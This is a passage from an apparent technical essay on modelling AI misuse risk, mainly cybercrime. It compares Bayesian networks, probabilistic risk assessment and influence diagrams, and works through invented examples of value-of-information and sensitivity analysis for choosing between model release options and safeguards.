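A Bayesian network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. After a wave of successful phishing, an analyst can enter the outcome and recalculate how likely it is that better emails, rather than weak filters, were responsible. The main drawback is the size of the tables. A node with three influences, each with three states, needs probabilities for 27 combinations, and one with six influences needs them for 729. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and filters adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks, and they acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities these networks need.

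*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives up precision to cover more kinds of harm. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how failures could combine into an accident. In the AI version, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. This broad coverage is meant to avoid "an excellent answer to the wrong question". Murray and colleagues object that the method could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

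To keep the work manageable, assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. They can estimate the likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A table then converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

These levels are too coarse for the developer's choice between safeguards. The lowest severity band covers damage from $10 million to $200 million. The four release options leave added losses ranging from $10 million with verified access to $100 million with open release, so all four receive a risk level of 4 if the losses are close to certain. At the other end of the table, cutting the chance of a global catastrophe from 50% to 5% leaves the level at 9. The bands are better suited to deciding which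 scenarios deserve a closer look. Assessors also record their reasoning for each band, so an analyst can later refine the scenarios that matter to the choice.

None of these methods requires the analyst to include the developer's options. Jackson and colleagues hope that a network could show which defence reduces risk the most, but choosing one also requires its cost. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for choices and for the losses or benefits that the decision-maker cares about. Decision analysts developed it in the 1970s. For the worked example, the diagram would have these nodes:

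| Node | Type | What influences it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team result | Uncertain quantity | How well the safeguards really work |
| Release option | Choice | Red-team result |
| Attempts per group | Uncertain quantity | Release option |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Uncertain quantity | Release option, how well the safeguards really work, firms' security |
| Added losses | Loss | Attempts, chance of success, number of groups, damage per break-in |
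| Safeguard costs and lost benefits | Loss | Release option |

An arrow into a choice node means the decision-maker will know that quantity before choosing. The developer will have the red-team result by the launch date but won't know how well the safeguards really work, so only the result has an arrow to the release option. Software can calculate the expected total cost of each option for each possible result. The diagram also helps the analyst leave out anything that doesn't affect a loss, such as how a group launders its ransom. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list influence diagrams alongside fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks as possible structures for AI risk models, and report no consensus on which suits which risk.

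### The case for and against finer detail

Smaller questions are often easier to answer. An expert asked for the number of break-ins per group must consider criminals' motives, their working speed and firms' defences at once. Splitting the question lets people with different knowledge answer different parts. It can also show which step holds attackers back and which tests are relevant. In the worked example, all the improvement in the success rate comes from stealing passwords, so a benchmark on exploiting software flaws would be a poor guide to this scenario, even if the model's score rose sharply.

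Murray and colleagues make this case for detail, but they also describe how it can reduce accuracy. An expert who estimates the overall chance of getting into a network can draw on experience of every way it happens. If the analyst instead calculates that chance from a list of routes, the calculation omits any route missing from the list. If groups could also bribe an employee, with a 10% chance of success, the true chance of getting in would be 46% instead of the 40% calculated from passwords and flaws.

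Experts may also picture different attacks. One might estimate the chance of stealing a password by email, while another estimates the chance of reaching the servers with a password obtained from an administrator by phone. Both estimates could be reasonable, but multiplying them might not give the probability of any real attack. Small errors compound too. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 35% of the time. If the experts put each step at 80%, their estimate for the whole attack is about 11%.

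The effort of estimating parameters also limits how detailed a model can be. The SaferAI models often have tens of parameters, most of which need estimates at five capability levels. Twenty such parameters would require 100 estimates from each expert, then another round after the discussion. To save time, the team skips the uplift estimate for cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since AI can't raise their success rate much.

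Adding parameters to a model also adds possible correlations between them. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be related, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat the parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so uplift at one step tends to come with uplift at another. Representing these correlations adds more parameters, which can be so uncertain that including them doesn't improve the model. With a coarser model, the expert still has to account for the correlations mentally, which may or may not work better.

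Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that sparse data can support much finer models, and they saw value in combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. The organisers' paper deserves some weight on this point because its authors include people who developed the SaferAI method, the Bayesian network proposal and the banded framework. However, the workshop didn't test any models against each other, and the paper leaves open how much detail is right.

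Participants also discussed how much of the risk a set of scenarios covers. Since any set leaves out some of the risk, many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing safeguards, but it can't show that a developer is under a risk limit. If the ransom scenario leaves $10 million in added losses under verified access, the developer still doesn't know whether it meets a $20 million limit on added losses from all cybercrime, because fraud and espionage might add another $15 million.

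This is one reason workshop participants leaned towards using separate models for separate questions (and comparing several models for a single question). An analyst determining whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear and reliable around that threshold, and probably one that uses cautious estimates. Choosing between safeguards requires a model that traces how each safeguard interrupts an attack. A single model used for both purposes is likely to distort one of the answers.

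### When to stop splitting

Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures every distinct way that AI could affect it. They also have several rules for when not to split:

- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary for success.
- Leave out a step if it would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since this would count the same obstacle twice.
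- Keep a step whole if choosing its parts would add more error than letting experts consider all the possibilities together. This is usually the case when there are data on how often the whole step succeeds but not on how.

These rules help make the estimate accurate, but a model can follow all of them and still contain a lot of detail that doesn't affect the choice. The analyst should therefore add a rule to split a step only if doing so could help them choose between the options. A split could help if the options affect the parts differently, or if estimating the parts could shift the total enough to change which option is best.

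The step in which the group locks the files has a 50% chance of success. An analyst could split it into disabling the backups and encrypting the data. None of the developer's safeguards affects one part more than the other, so the split matters only if it changes the overall estimate. If everything else stays the same, monitoring is the cheapest option when the chance of locking the files is between about 16% and 75%, which corresponds to added losses of $32.5 million to $150 million. The step can stay whole unless the experts think the true chance could plausibly lie outside that range. Under the $20 million risk limit, however, monitoring becomes acceptable once the chance falls to 25%, so the same split could be worth making.

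Splitting the attackers is more useful. Some groups send so many requests to the AI model that monitoring easily spots them, while others are careful. Suppose monitoring stops 80% of the break-ins that get past the refusals when high-volume groups are responsible, but only 20% when careful groups are. The earlier figures implicitly assumed an even mix. Other mixes give different results:

| Share of break-ins by high-volume groups | Added losses left after refusals and monitoring | Total cost with monitoring | Cheapest option |
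|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20.8M | $35.8M | Monitoring |
| 50% | $40M | $55M | Monitoring |
| 10% | $59.2M | $74.2M | Verified customers, at $70M |

If high-volume groups cause less than about 19% of these break-ins, restricting access to verified customers becomes the cheapest option. So the developer has good reason to separate the two types of attacker and find out how common each is.

The right level of detail also depends on who is deciding. The developer may not need separate estimates for stolen passwords and unpatched flaws if its safeguards work equally well against both. But the firm considering security keys needs them, because the keys block only the password route. They reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds from 12.5% to 5%, which prevents 60% of the firm's expected loss of $35,000 a year after the release, or $21,000. The firm should not buy the keys for $30,000, a price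 that looked good on the assumption that they would stop every break-in.

To apply the rule, the analyst has to guess in advance how much refining an estimate could change it. A wide range is safer, because a range that is too wide leads at worst to an unnecessary split, while one that is too narrow can cause the analyst to miss the step on which the choice depends.

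## Calculating what a piece of information is worth

After deciding how finely to split the model, an analyst still has to decide which of its uncertain quantities deserve more research. To value that research, the analyst needs the probability of each possible case and the total cost of every option in that case.

### A release decision with two unknowns

The developer's decision has three options and two unknowns, so it is small enough to work through by hand. The figures are again invented, replace the earlier ones, and are in millions of dollars a year. If the developer releases the model without safeguards, misuse causes a loss of 300 with probability 0.3 or 20 with probability 0.7. The loss might be large if criminal groups adopt the model quickly, and small if most of them keep their existing tools.

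Option A is to release the model as it is, which costs nothing beyond the loss. Option B is to add safeguards, which cost 40 and are equally likely to prevent 90% or 30% of the loss, whatever its size. Option C is to withhold the model, which prevents the whole loss but costs 150 in lost benefits.

The average loss is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 20 = 104, and the safeguards stop 60% of it on average. The expected totals are therefore 104 for A, 40 + 0.4 × 104 = 81.6 for B, and 150 for C. A developer that wants the lowest expected total cost chooses B. But two unknowns with two values each make four possible cases:

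| Loss without safeguards | Share stopped by safeguards | Probability | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best option | Saving compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 0.15 | 300 | 70 | 150 | B | 0 |
| 300 | 30% | 0.15 | 300 | 250 | 150 | C | 100 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.35 | 20 | 42 | 150 | A | 22 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.35 | 20 | 54 | 150 | A | 34 |

B has the lowest average cost, yet there is only a 15% chance that it will turn out to have been the best choice.

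### Perfect information about everything, or about one thing

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning which row of the table is true before choosing. Here it is the average of the last column, weighted by probability:

0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.35 × 22 + 0.35 × 34 = 34.6

The first row adds nothing because the developer would choose B anyway.

The general formula gives the same answer. Let T be the total cost of an option, let E stand for the average over everything uncertain, and let min pick the option with the lowest value:

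EVPI = min E[T] − E[min T]

The first term is the lowest average cost the developer can achieve if it chooses without knowing which case is true, which is 81.6. The second term is the average cost if it learns the true case before choosing. That cost is 70, 150, 20 or 20, depending on the case, and 47 on average. The difference between the two terms is 34.6. Health economists usually maximise a net benefit instead of minimising a cost, so their version of the formula replaces "min" with "max" and swaps the two terms.

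EVPI can't be negative under this decision rule, because a developer can always ignore what it learns. No research for this decision can be worth more than $34.6 million, so the developer can turn down a $40 million research programme without looking at its design.

Usually research can settle only part of the uncertainty. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one parameter, or one group of parameters, while the rest stay uncertain. If φ is the part that becomes known and the vertical bar means "given", then:

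EVPPI = min E[T] − E[min E[T | φ]]

Suppose the developer learns the size of the loss but not the strength of the safeguards. If the loss is 300, the expected totals are 300 for A, 160 for B and 150 for C, so it withholds the model. If the loss is 20, it releases the model as it is, for a total of 20. The expected total is therefore 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 20 = 59. This is 22.6 less than the 81.6 expected without the information, so the EVPPI for the misuse loss is 22.6.

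Now suppose the developer learns only how well the safeguards work. If they stop 90% of the loss, B costs 50.4 and remains the best choice. If they stop 30%, they cost 40 but prevent only 31.2 in expected losses, so the developer does better to release the model without them, at an expected cost of 104. The average of 50.4 and 104 is 77.2, and the EVPPI for safeguard strength is only 4.4. By these figures, a developer that could answer just one of the two questions should be willing to pay about five times as much for the answer about misuse.

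### Why the parts don't add up

The two EVPPIs add up to 27, which is 7.6 less than the EVPI, because knowing one answer changes what the other is worth. A developer that has learned only that the loss will be 300 withholds the model, which costs 150. If it then learns that the safeguards stop 90% of the loss, it can release the model with safeguards at a cost of 70 and save 80. If the loss is 20, the second answer is worth nothing, since A is best either way. The chance that the loss is 300 and the safeguards stop 90% of it is 0.15, so the second answer is worth 0.15 × 80 = 12 on average. Adding the 22.6 that it is worth to learn the loss first gives the full EVPI of 34.6.

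So a test of the safeguards is worth nearly three times as much to a developer that already knows how large the loss will be. An analyst who dropped safeguard strength from the research plan because its EVPPI was only 4.4 would miss this added value.

The values of two pieces of information, each calculated on its own, can also add up to more than the value of having both. Suppose a system has two possible flaws, each present independently with probability 0.5. Either flaw, or both together, would cause a loss of 100, and withholding the system causes a loss of 70. Without more information, release has an expected loss of 75, so the developer withholds. Checking for either flaw alone is worth 10, because half of the time the check finds nothing and the expected loss from release falls to 50. Both checks together are worth 17.5 rather than 20, because if one flaw is present, the developer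 will withhold the system whatever the other check finds.

Neither pattern is unusual. According to *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis*, values of perfect information add up only under certain conditions, and in a large proportion of decisions they don't add up even approximately. It is therefore safer to calculate EVPPI for each group of parameters that one piece of research would reveal together. For instance, a trial of the safeguards against hired attackers might show both how many attempts get through and how long the attackers keep trying.

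### What an imperfect study is worth

No real study will tell the developer for certain whether the loss will be 300 or 20. Suppose one is available that gives a warning 80% of the time when the loss will be 300, and a false alarm 20% of the time when it will be 20. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from seeing the study's result, X, before choosing:

EVSI = min E[T] − E[min E[T | X]]

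The study gives a warning with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the loss is 300 after a warning is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%. Without a warning it is 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or just under 10%. The developer can then recalculate the expected totals:

| Result | Probability | Expected loss without safeguards | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
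| Warning | 0.38 | 196.8 | 196.8 | 118.7 | 150 | B |
| No warning | 0.62 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 58.8 | 150 | A |

The average cost with the study is 0.38 × 118.7 + 0.62 × 47.1, or 74.32, so the EVSI is 7.28. That is less than a third of the 22.6 that perfect knowledge of the loss would be worth, even though the study is right 80% of the time. A warning doesn't change the decision, because the developer would withhold the model only if the chance of the larger loss were above about 91%. All of the study's value comes from the other result, which leads the developer to drop the safeguards and save 11.7 on average.

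A safety team might be uncomfortable that the study's only effect is to remove safeguards, with a 6% chance that it will lead the developer to remove them when the loss is 300. The EVSI already includes the full loss in those cases, but a 6% chance of losing 300 counts the same as a certain loss of 18. A developer that could not survive a loss of 300 should replace it with a larger figure before using the formula.

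More data usually raises EVSI, with diminishing returns. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, a study of treatments for elderly stroke patients, the EVSI of a hypothetical new trial rose from €1,697 to €7,549 per patient as its sample size increased, compared with an EVPI of €8,959.

### Subtracting the costs of the study and the delay

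The net benefit of a study is what remains after the developer pays for it and for any delay:

Net benefit = EVSI − cost of the study − cost of the delay

If the study costs 2 and each month of delay costs 3, a one-month study has a net benefit of 7.28 − 2 − 3 = 2.28 and is worth doing. A two-month study that is no more accurate has a net benefit of −0.72, so the developer should choose B straight away. The study breaks even at a delay of about 1.8 months.

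This assumes the choice stands for one year. In health economics, the analyst multiplies the value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment the decision will affect, and discounts those in later years. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) gives the usual period as 5 to 15 years, and shorter where new treatments arrive quickly. AI models are replaced much sooner. If the developer expects to replace its model after six months, the EVSI halves to 3.64, and even the one-month study no longer covers its costs. But a study of how criminals use one model may also inform decisions about its successor.

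The developer might also avoid the delay by releasing the model while the study is under way. Vervaart compares two such policies for new medicines, approving a drug while researchers collect more data and withholding approval until they have it. The example is a pair of drugs for advanced kidney cancer, which British regulators assessed when only 156 of the 861 patients in the trial had died. If the health service could reverse its approval, the best policy was to approve the drugs at once and reassess them after 18 more months of data. If reversing the approval took six months longer, it was better to wait. In practice, health systems in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany have found it difficult to stop paying for a drug once they have started.

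In the worked example, the developer could release the model with safeguards, run the study, and remove the safeguards if there is no warning. A one-month study would then inform the remaining eleven months of the year. Assuming that costs and losses are spread evenly and that switching is free, the study's net benefit is 7.28 × 11/12 − 2, or 4.67, about twice that of waiting. Even the two-month study would have a net benefit of 4.07. Releasing first works here because B is the best option before the study and the developer can easily switch from B to A. It would be a poor plan if the study might show that the model should never have been released and users could already have downloaded copies by then.

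### Computing the values for larger models

A risk model with twenty parameters has too many cases for a table. The analyst can estimate its EVPI by running a Monte Carlo simulation that records the total cost of each option, treating each draw as one row of the table. EVPPI is harder to estimate, because after learning one parameter the developer would still have to average over all the others.

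The traditional solution is a simulation inside a simulation. The computer draws a value for the parameter of interest, holds it fixed, draws the other parameters many times, and finds the option with the lowest average cost. It then repeats this with another value. With 1,000 outer draws and 1,000 inner draws, this takes a million runs of the model. If each run simulates 10,000 patients or attackers, the computer has to simulate ten billion of them in total.

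Using fewer inner draws saves time but makes the estimated value of the information too high. With only ten draws, the average cost calculated for each option depends partly on luck, and the computer picks whichever option happened to do well. Some of the developer's apparent gain from the information is therefore just noise.

Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, replaced the inner simulation with a regression. Their method has three steps:

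1. Run the model several thousand times, drawing all the parameters each time, and record the parameters and the total cost of each option.
2. For each option, fit a smooth curve that predicts total cost from the parameter of interest. The effects of the other parameters look like random scatter around the curve, so its height estimates the average cost given that parameter.
3. For each run, read the predicted cost of every option off the curves and take the lowest. Average these, then subtract the result from the lowest of the options' average predicted costs.

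Strong and colleagues tested the regression method on a made-up comparison of two drugs with 19 uncertain parameters. The true EVPPI for the two response rates was about £248. The nested method gave £352 from 10,000 runs of the model, split into 1,000 outer draws with 10 inner draws each. The regression gave £235 from the same number of runs, with a standard error of about £16, and took less than a second. The nested method would have needed about ten million runs to do equally well.

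*Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) applies the same idea to EVSI. For each run, the computer also simulates the result that the study would produce if that run's parameters were true. The analyst then predicts the cost of each option from the study result instead of the parameter. In the worked example, the study has only two possible results, so the analyst can take the average for each result instead of fitting a curve. About 3,800 of the 10,000 simulated cases would come with a warning, and the average total for B in those cases would be close to 118.7. Before this method, the calculation could be impractical. Strong and colleagues mention two earlier projects in which it would have taken 7.5 days and 37.5 days. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* has since used the regression method to compare 24 designs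 for a trial of an online weight-maintenance programme, using 3,000 runs of an existing model and a free web tool.

An analyst could apply this to the SaferAI cyber models, which already use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate harm. The analyst would also need to calculate the total cost of each release option in every run. Each run must use the same random draws for all options, so that if criminals are unusually active in a run, they are unusually active under every option.

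Regression also works well when parameters are moderately correlated. The nested method has to sample the remaining parameters from their distribution conditional on the fixed one, which can be hard to derive. Regression needs only the original runs. If a model that is good at writing malware also tends to be good at hiding it, those runs already include that correlation, and the EVPPI for the first skill will include the value of what we would learn about the second.

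The simplest kind of regression tends to fail when more than about six parameters of interest interact, and the more flexible alternative slows down sharply as the number of runs grows. In their guide for health modellers, Jackson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 runs to value several parameters together, and they warn that no regression method is reliable in every case. *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* addresses the hardest models, those with many parameters of interest and highly correlated estimates, and describes regression as impracticable for them.

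### When the decision rule is a risk limit

These formulas assume that the developer minimises expected total cost. Under a different rule, information can appear harmful. Suppose the developer must pick the cheapest option that keeps expected losses from misuse below 50. Without more information, it can choose B, which leaves expected losses of 41.6. If it learns that the safeguards stop 90% of the loss, it keeps B, at a total cost of 50.4. If it learns that they stop only 30%, B would leave losses of 72.8, which is over the limit, so the developer must withhold the model, at a total cost of 150. The average total cost rises from 81.6 to 100.2, so the test of the safeguards has a value of −18.6.

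Such a rule gives developers a financial reason not to test their safeguards. But the test reduces the average misuse loss from 41.6 to 5.2, and a regulator may have set the limit because it gives those losses more weight than their dollar value. An analyst working with a risk limit should therefore report the change in losses alongside the change in cost.

### Barrett's version for global catastrophes

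Adding losses to costs is hardest when the harm is the collapse of civilisation. Published estimates of what it is worth to prevent a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, according to Anthony Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*. Barrett, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a value-of-information formula that doesn't need such an estimate. The decision-maker picks the measure that lowers the annual probability of a global catastrophe the most per dollar:

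Cost-effectiveness = (p₀ − p) / c

Here p₀ is the probability if nobody does anything new, p is the probability with the measure in place, and c is what the measure costs. Barrett treats every global catastrophe as equally bad, so the comparison doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

The value of research, w, is the most that the decision-maker could pay for it without ending up with less risk reduction per dollar than before. If b is the measure that looks best before the research and a is the one that looks best after it, the break-even condition is:

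(p₀ − p_b) / c_b = (p₀ − p_a) / (c_a + w)

Solving for w gives:

w = c_b × (p₀ − p_a) / (p₀ − p_b) − c_a

For example, if the funder was going to spend $100 million and research identifies a measure that lowers the risk just as much for $50 million, w is $50 million. Barrett's final formula averages w over all the simulated cases.

The derivation in the appendix has a gap. Barrett starts from averages of ratios, rewrites them as ratios of averages, solves for w, and then turns the result back into an average of ratios. Barrett justifies these steps by saying that the operations are linear and that risks and costs are uncorrelated. But division isn't linear. The average of 1/1 and 1/3 is 2/3, while one divided by the average of 1 and 3 is 1/2. Costs and risk reductions also become correlated once the funder uses research to choose which measure to buy, because a more expensive measure may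 reduce risk more.

The gap makes a large difference in Barrett's example, which compares two measures. Tracking and redirecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion and helps only against asteroids that telescopes can easily see. Stockpiling a year's food for everyone costs $1.8 trillion, but could help people survive asteroid impacts, dark comet impacts, and nuclear war. When the analysis includes nuclear war, food has the higher average cost-effectiveness and is the better measure in 80% of simulated cases. Barrett puts the value of perfect information at $2 billion. When the analysis excludes nuclear war, asteroid tracking is better in 99.9% of cases and the value falls to $400 million.

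Barrett calculated w separately in each simulated case and averaged the results. Where research confirms the original choice, w is zero, so the $2 billion comes from the 20% of cases in which tracking is the better option, at an average of about $10 billion each. The previous line of the appendix uses a ratio of averages instead, and a rough calculation with that method and Barrett's inputs puts the value of the research above $100 billion. The figure is higher because research would spare the funder a $1.8 trillion stockpile in a fifth of cases, mostly ones in which the stockpile would have achieved relatively little. Average spending therefore falls by much more than average risk reduction does.

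The $400 million is also fragile because it depends on about 10 of the 10,000 simulated cases, in which w averages around $400 billion. Barrett describes the models as notional and meant only to illustrate the method, and neither figure should be used as a research budget.

Barrett also claims that research can have a positive value even if the best option is the same before and after it. The standard definition rules this out, and so does Barrett's own formula when applied case by case. If a and b are the same measure, the ratio of risk reductions is 1, so w is c − c, or zero. Using ratios of averages doesn't make the value positive either, because unbiased research leaves the expected risk reduction of a given measure unchanged on average.

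A positive value here is an arithmetic error that appears only if the computer draws the "before" and "after" figures independently of each other. Suppose a $100 million measure prevents either one or three units of risk, with equal odds. Its average reduction is 2, and the average of one divided by its reduction is 2/3. The formula then gives $100 million × 2 × 2/3 − $100 million, or about $33 million, for research that changes nothing.

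The claim holds if it means only that the best option will *probably* stay the same. Research that doesn't change the choice of measure can also be useful if it shows how to carry out the measure more cheaply, or how much of it to buy. The standard formula will count this value once the analyst lists the cheaper methods and different amounts as options.

A more basic limitation of Barrett's approach is that it can rank measures but can't show whether any of them is worth its cost. Doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero in his model, so any measure that lowers the risk beats it. This may not matter to a funder with a fixed budget for preventing catastrophes, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to compare the harm with the benefits. The developer can instead keep the standard formula and repeat the calculation with different prices for harm. Vervaart does this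 for the kidney cancer drugs. When the value of a year of healthy life falls from £30,000 to £8,000, the best policy changes from approving the drugs during the research to waiting for the results.

In the worked example, counting every dollar of misuse loss twice raises the EVSI of the study from 7.28 to about 18. It also reverses which result changes the developer's decision. B is still the best choice without the study, but the developer now keeps the safeguards if there is no warning and withholds the model if there is one.

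## Ranking parameters by whether they change the choice

Before paying for research on a model with twenty parameters, an analyst needs a shortlist of parameters to study. Sensitivity analysis, a group of methods that show how a model's result depends on its inputs, offers several ways to make one. Most rank parameters by their effect on the estimated harm, but a parameter can greatly change that estimate without changing the choice.

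Adding a third unknown to the release decision from the previous section shows the problem. The developer can release the model as it is (A), add safeguards at a cost of 40 (B) or withhold it at a cost of 150 (C). All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Misuse would cause a loss of 300 with probability 0.3 or 20 with probability 0.7, and the safeguards are equally likely to stop 90% or 30% of it. Now suppose the analyst also counts losses from crime unrelated to the model, which are equally likely to be 100 or 2,100 whatever the developer does. This raises every option's expected total by 1,100, so B is still the best choice, at 1,181.6.

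### How much each unknown moves the estimate

The simplest way to rank parameters is to change one at a time, from its lowest to its highest plausible value, while holding the others at their averages. Analysts usually draw the results as a "tornado diagram", a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. For option B, the background crime changes the total by 2,000, the misuse loss by 112 and the strength of the safeguards by 62.4. The method takes only a few runs of the model, but it ignores how likely the extreme values are and can miss effects that appear only when two parameters change together.

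Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, take both into account. They divide up the variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from the mean. If T is the total cost of an option and X is a parameter, the basic index is:

S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

The numerator measures how much the average total varies with the value of X. Leaving out the background crime for now, the total for B has a variance of 5,089. Learning the misuse loss would move the average total to 160 or 48, which accounts for 52% of that variance. Safeguard strength accounts for 19%. The other 29% comes from their interaction, because weak safeguards cost the developer more when the misuse loss is larger. A second version of the index, the total effect, counts each interaction in full for every parameter involved, which raises the misuse loss to 81% and safeguard strength to 48%.

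The background crime has a variance of one million. Including it accounts for about 99.5% of the variance under B and reduces the misuse loss's share to 0.26%. But background crime adds the same amount to every option, so learning it cannot change the choice, and its EVPPI is zero. An analyst who ranked parameters by their share of the variance would still spend the research budget on crime statistics.

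Variance can be a poor summary when a few extreme outcomes dominate. Borgonovo's delta, proposed by the statistician Emanuele Borgonovo, compares whole probability distributions instead. If f is the distribution of the total, then:

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(t) − f(t | X)| dt ]

Delta is zero if learning X never changes the distribution, and it can't exceed one. In the worked example, background crime and safeguard strength both score 0.50, while misuse loss, the parameter most worth learning, scores lowest at 0.42. This is partly because the example has only eight possible totals, all different, so delta measures how much probability shifts between them but not how far apart they are. A model with continuous losses would change the scores for safeguard strength and misuse loss, but background crime would still score 0.50 as long as its low and high values led to totals that didn't overlap.

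An easy improvement is to analyse the difference in cost between two options instead of the cost of one, so that the background crime cancels out. Misuse loss accounts for 71% of the variance in the difference between A and B, safeguard strength for 12%, and their interaction for the rest. The analyst can calculate this from existing simulation runs. It still doesn't measure whether the choice changes, because the difference can vary a great deal without changing sign.

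### Where the added harm comes from

Shapley attribution, originally a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game, divides a change in the estimate among the factors behind it. In the earlier break-in example, the extra attempts alone added 1.2 of the four new break-ins per group, the higher success rate alone added 2.5, and their interaction added the other 0.3. Shapley attribution averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders in which the factors could change, which here splits the 0.3 equally. It therefore attributes 34% of the increase to the attempts and 66% to the success rate.

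This calculation does not account for uncertainty. The shares would be the same even if experts knew the attempts and success rates exactly and had nothing left to learn. The figures can still help with choosing a safeguard, because they show the most it could achieve. A safeguard that removed all of the AI model's effect on the success rate would leave 1.2 added break-ins per group, while one that removed its effect on the number of attempts would leave 2.5.

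Nuclear engineers use importance measures to compare a plant's current risk with what it would be if one component never failed, or always did. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the current risk that would disappear if the component never failed. Risk reduction worth is the current risk divided by the risk if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component always failed, divided by the current risk.

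The same measures apply to the two routes into a company's network. With the AI model, an attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time. If stolen passwords never worked, it would succeed 5% of the time, so the password route has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 60% and a risk reduction worth of 2.5. For unpatched flaws, the figures are 25% and 1.33. If either route always worked, attempts would succeed 25% of the time, so both have a risk achievement worth of 2. Blocking the password route would therefore help more than blocking the route through unpatched flaws, but a complete failure of either defence would be equally bad.

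These measures come closer to informing a decision because someone could make the change they describe. The 60%, for instance, is the share of its expected loss that the firm in the earlier example could prevent by buying security keys, although that figure is uncertain.

### How far a parameter can move before the choice changes

A switching value is the value of a parameter at which the best option changes. To find one, the analyst holds the other parameters at their averages and sets the costs of two options equal. If p is the probability of the high misuse loss, the expected loss is 20 + 280p. At average strength, the safeguards leave 40% of it, which gives two switching values:

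- A and B cost the same when 20 + 280p = 40 + 0.4 × (20 + 280p), so p = 0.167.
- B and C cost the same when 40 + 0.4 × (20 + 280p) = 150, so p = 0.911.

B is the best choice at any probability between them. Two people who put the probability at 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore both choose B, and don't need to settle their disagreement first. B also remains best as long as the safeguards are expected to stop more than 38% of the loss. The background crime has no switching value, because it cancels out of both equations.

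Switching values also show how accurate a study must be to change the decision. The study in the previous section was right 80% of the time, whether the loss was going to be high or low. A similar study would have to be right more than 68% of the time for the absence of a warning to push p below 0.167 and lead the developer to drop the safeguards, and more than 96% of the time for a warning to push p above 0.911. A study that is right 65% of the time has no value for this decision because neither result would change it.

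Switching values are a good first screen because analysts can calculate them without agreeing on any probabilities for the parameter. But changing one parameter at a time can hide a change of choice. Suppose p is 0.25 and the safeguards stop 42% of the loss. Either figure alone would still favor the safeguards, but with both, the safeguards cost 40 and prevent an expected loss of only 37.8. It is safer to check combinations as well. In this example, B beats A only when the share stopped multiplied by the expected loss is more than 40.

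A parameter close to its switching value isn't necessarily important either. One parameter may only have to move by 5% to change the choice, but experts may already know it to within 1%. Another may have to double, but be so uncertain that it easily could.

### The chance of a change and the gain from it

Analysts can rank parameters by the probability that learning each one would change the choice. However, Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that a likely change may bring only a trivial gain. If two monitoring services are almost equally good, better information might reverse the choice half the time but save very little. Felli and Hazen make the same objection to measures based on switching values and on entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and conclude that all of these measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision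 is.

They recommend EVPPI instead, which equals the chance that the choice changes multiplied by the average gain when it does. Learning the misuse loss always changes the developer's choice and gains 22.6 on average. Learning the strength of the safeguards changes the choice half the time and gains 8.8 when it does, so its EVPPI is 4.4. The rankings for the three unknowns, based on the total cost of B where they need a single option, are:

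| Unknown | One-at-a-time range | Share of variance | Delta | Chance of changing the choice | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background crime | 2,000 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| Misuse loss | 112 | 0.26% | 0.42 | 100% | 22.6 |
| Safeguard strength | 62.4 | 0.10% | 0.50 | 50% | 4.4 |

Rankings can also disagree in real decisions. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) reanalyzed a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery followed by radiation was the best treatment, with an expected gain of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had used graphs of switching values to judge the choice sensitive to five parameters, above all to how much adding radiation improves on surgery alone. Felli and Hazen found that learning any one of the five would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable single parameter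 to learn was the chance of disease-free survival with radiation alone, which the original analysts had not flagged. Removing all the uncertainty would have gained about six weeks.

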